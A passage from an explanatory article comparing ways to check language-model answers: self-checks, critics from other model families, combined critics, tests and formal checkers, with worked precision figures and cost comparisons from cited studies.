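| None | 8,500 | 1,500 | 85.0% | 0% |
| Self-check | 8,075 | 1,125 | 87.8% | 8.0% |
| Critic from another family | 8,075 | 675 | 92.3% | 12.5% |
| Both, with independent mistakes | 7,671 | 506 | 93.8% | 18.2% |

If both cost the same to run, the other critic is clearly better than the self-check, because it stops 450 more wrong answers and rejects no more of the right ones. Requiring both to accept an answer is a harder choice, because it stops another 169 wrong answers but also rejects another 404 right ones. That may be worthwhile if a wrong answer could do serious damage, but wasteful if the author model is drafting suggestions that someone will read anyway.

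The last row assumes that the two critics make mistakes independently, so the self-check accepts 75% of the 675 wrong answers that the other critic accepted. If the two models share errors, the self-check is more likely to accept these answers than the author's other wrong answers. If it accepts 90% of them, 608 wrong answers remain and precision falls from 93.8% to 92.7%.

If the self-check accepts all 675 remaining wrong answers, it still rejects 404 right ones, so precision is 91.9%, slightly lower than with the other critic alone. A second critic raises precision only if it accepts a smaller share of the remaining wrong answers than of the remaining right ones. Here, it would have to accept less than 95% of the wrong answers.

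Saad-Falcon and colleagues rely on a similar assumption when they combine critics. They used up to 33 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and gave more weight to the more accurate ones. They estimated each critic's accuracy from how often the critics agreed, which requires very few known answers. This method assumes that once you know whether an answer is right, one critic's verdict doesn't help you predict another's. If critics agree because they share an error, the method will overestimate their accuracy.

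Shared errors can limit what a group of critics achieves, but the group can still be useful. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote many answers to each question and the combined critics chose among them, average accuracy reached 87.7%, compared with 86.7% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini on the same tasks.

### Tests and formal checkers

A subtle flaw is no easier to see in a fresh context or with a critic from another model family. Countering the difficulty effect requires a more capable critic or evidence from outside the model. For example, running a program can expose an error that a critic would miss by reading the code, and the result does not depend on whether the critic shares the author's beliefs.

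Tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include. Shen and colleagues found that the stricter tests rejected 2,682 of 14,446 code changes (18.6%) that had passed the benchmark's original tests. The Claude critics could write their own tests, but at high effort they typically ran only one or two per review and still accepted about half of the wrong changes. A critic that misunderstands the task as the author did may also test for the wrong behaviour.

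Formal checkers are stricter. Lean, for example, checks every step of a mathematical proof written in its own language, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that it cannot process every proof. Someone also has to translate an ordinary question into Lean's language, and if the translation is wrong, Lean can accept a valid proof of the wrong question.

### When a self-check is enough

Self-checking can work well when an answer is hard to find but easy to confirm. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long web searches. One question asks for a 1992 video game, given clues about other games in its series, such as the fifth being the first with a Chinese dub. Finding it may mean looking through many candidates, but checking a proposed game takes only a few searches.

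The same model found answers and checked them with the same search tools, and only its instructions changed. GLM-4.5, an open model, used about 75 searches to find an answer and 18 to check one. A majority vote among eight attempts was right 35.7% of the time. When the model also checked the answers and its confidence scores were used to weight the votes, accuracy rose to 45% with about 100 more searches. Voting among 32 attempts without a check reached 40.8% and took about 560 more searches. K2, another open model, improved from about 10% to 18% with a check and to 15.2% with more attempts.

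Zeng and colleagues used 100 questions, so differences of a few points are uncertain. K2 also organised the search results in every run, so GLM-4.5 had some help from another model. The advantage of checking over solving shrinks when answers are easier to find. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, a Qwen3 model needed 9.7 searches to solve a problem and 7.9 to check an answer. The experiments with GLM-4.5 and K2 show that a self-check can be useful, but they do not compare it with a check by a model from another family.

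Self-checking can be the better choice on cost, even without outside evidence. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5's review of its own programs added $0.12 and 29 seconds per problem, compared with $0.25 and 74 seconds for Claude's review. Each additional problem solved cost about $0.95 with self-review and $1.40 with cross-review. A team that checks its work with the same model also doesn't have to use a second supplier or send private code to another company. In the invented example, a team that could only self-check would still stop 375 of the 1,500 wrong answers, but the author would also have to replace 425 right ones.
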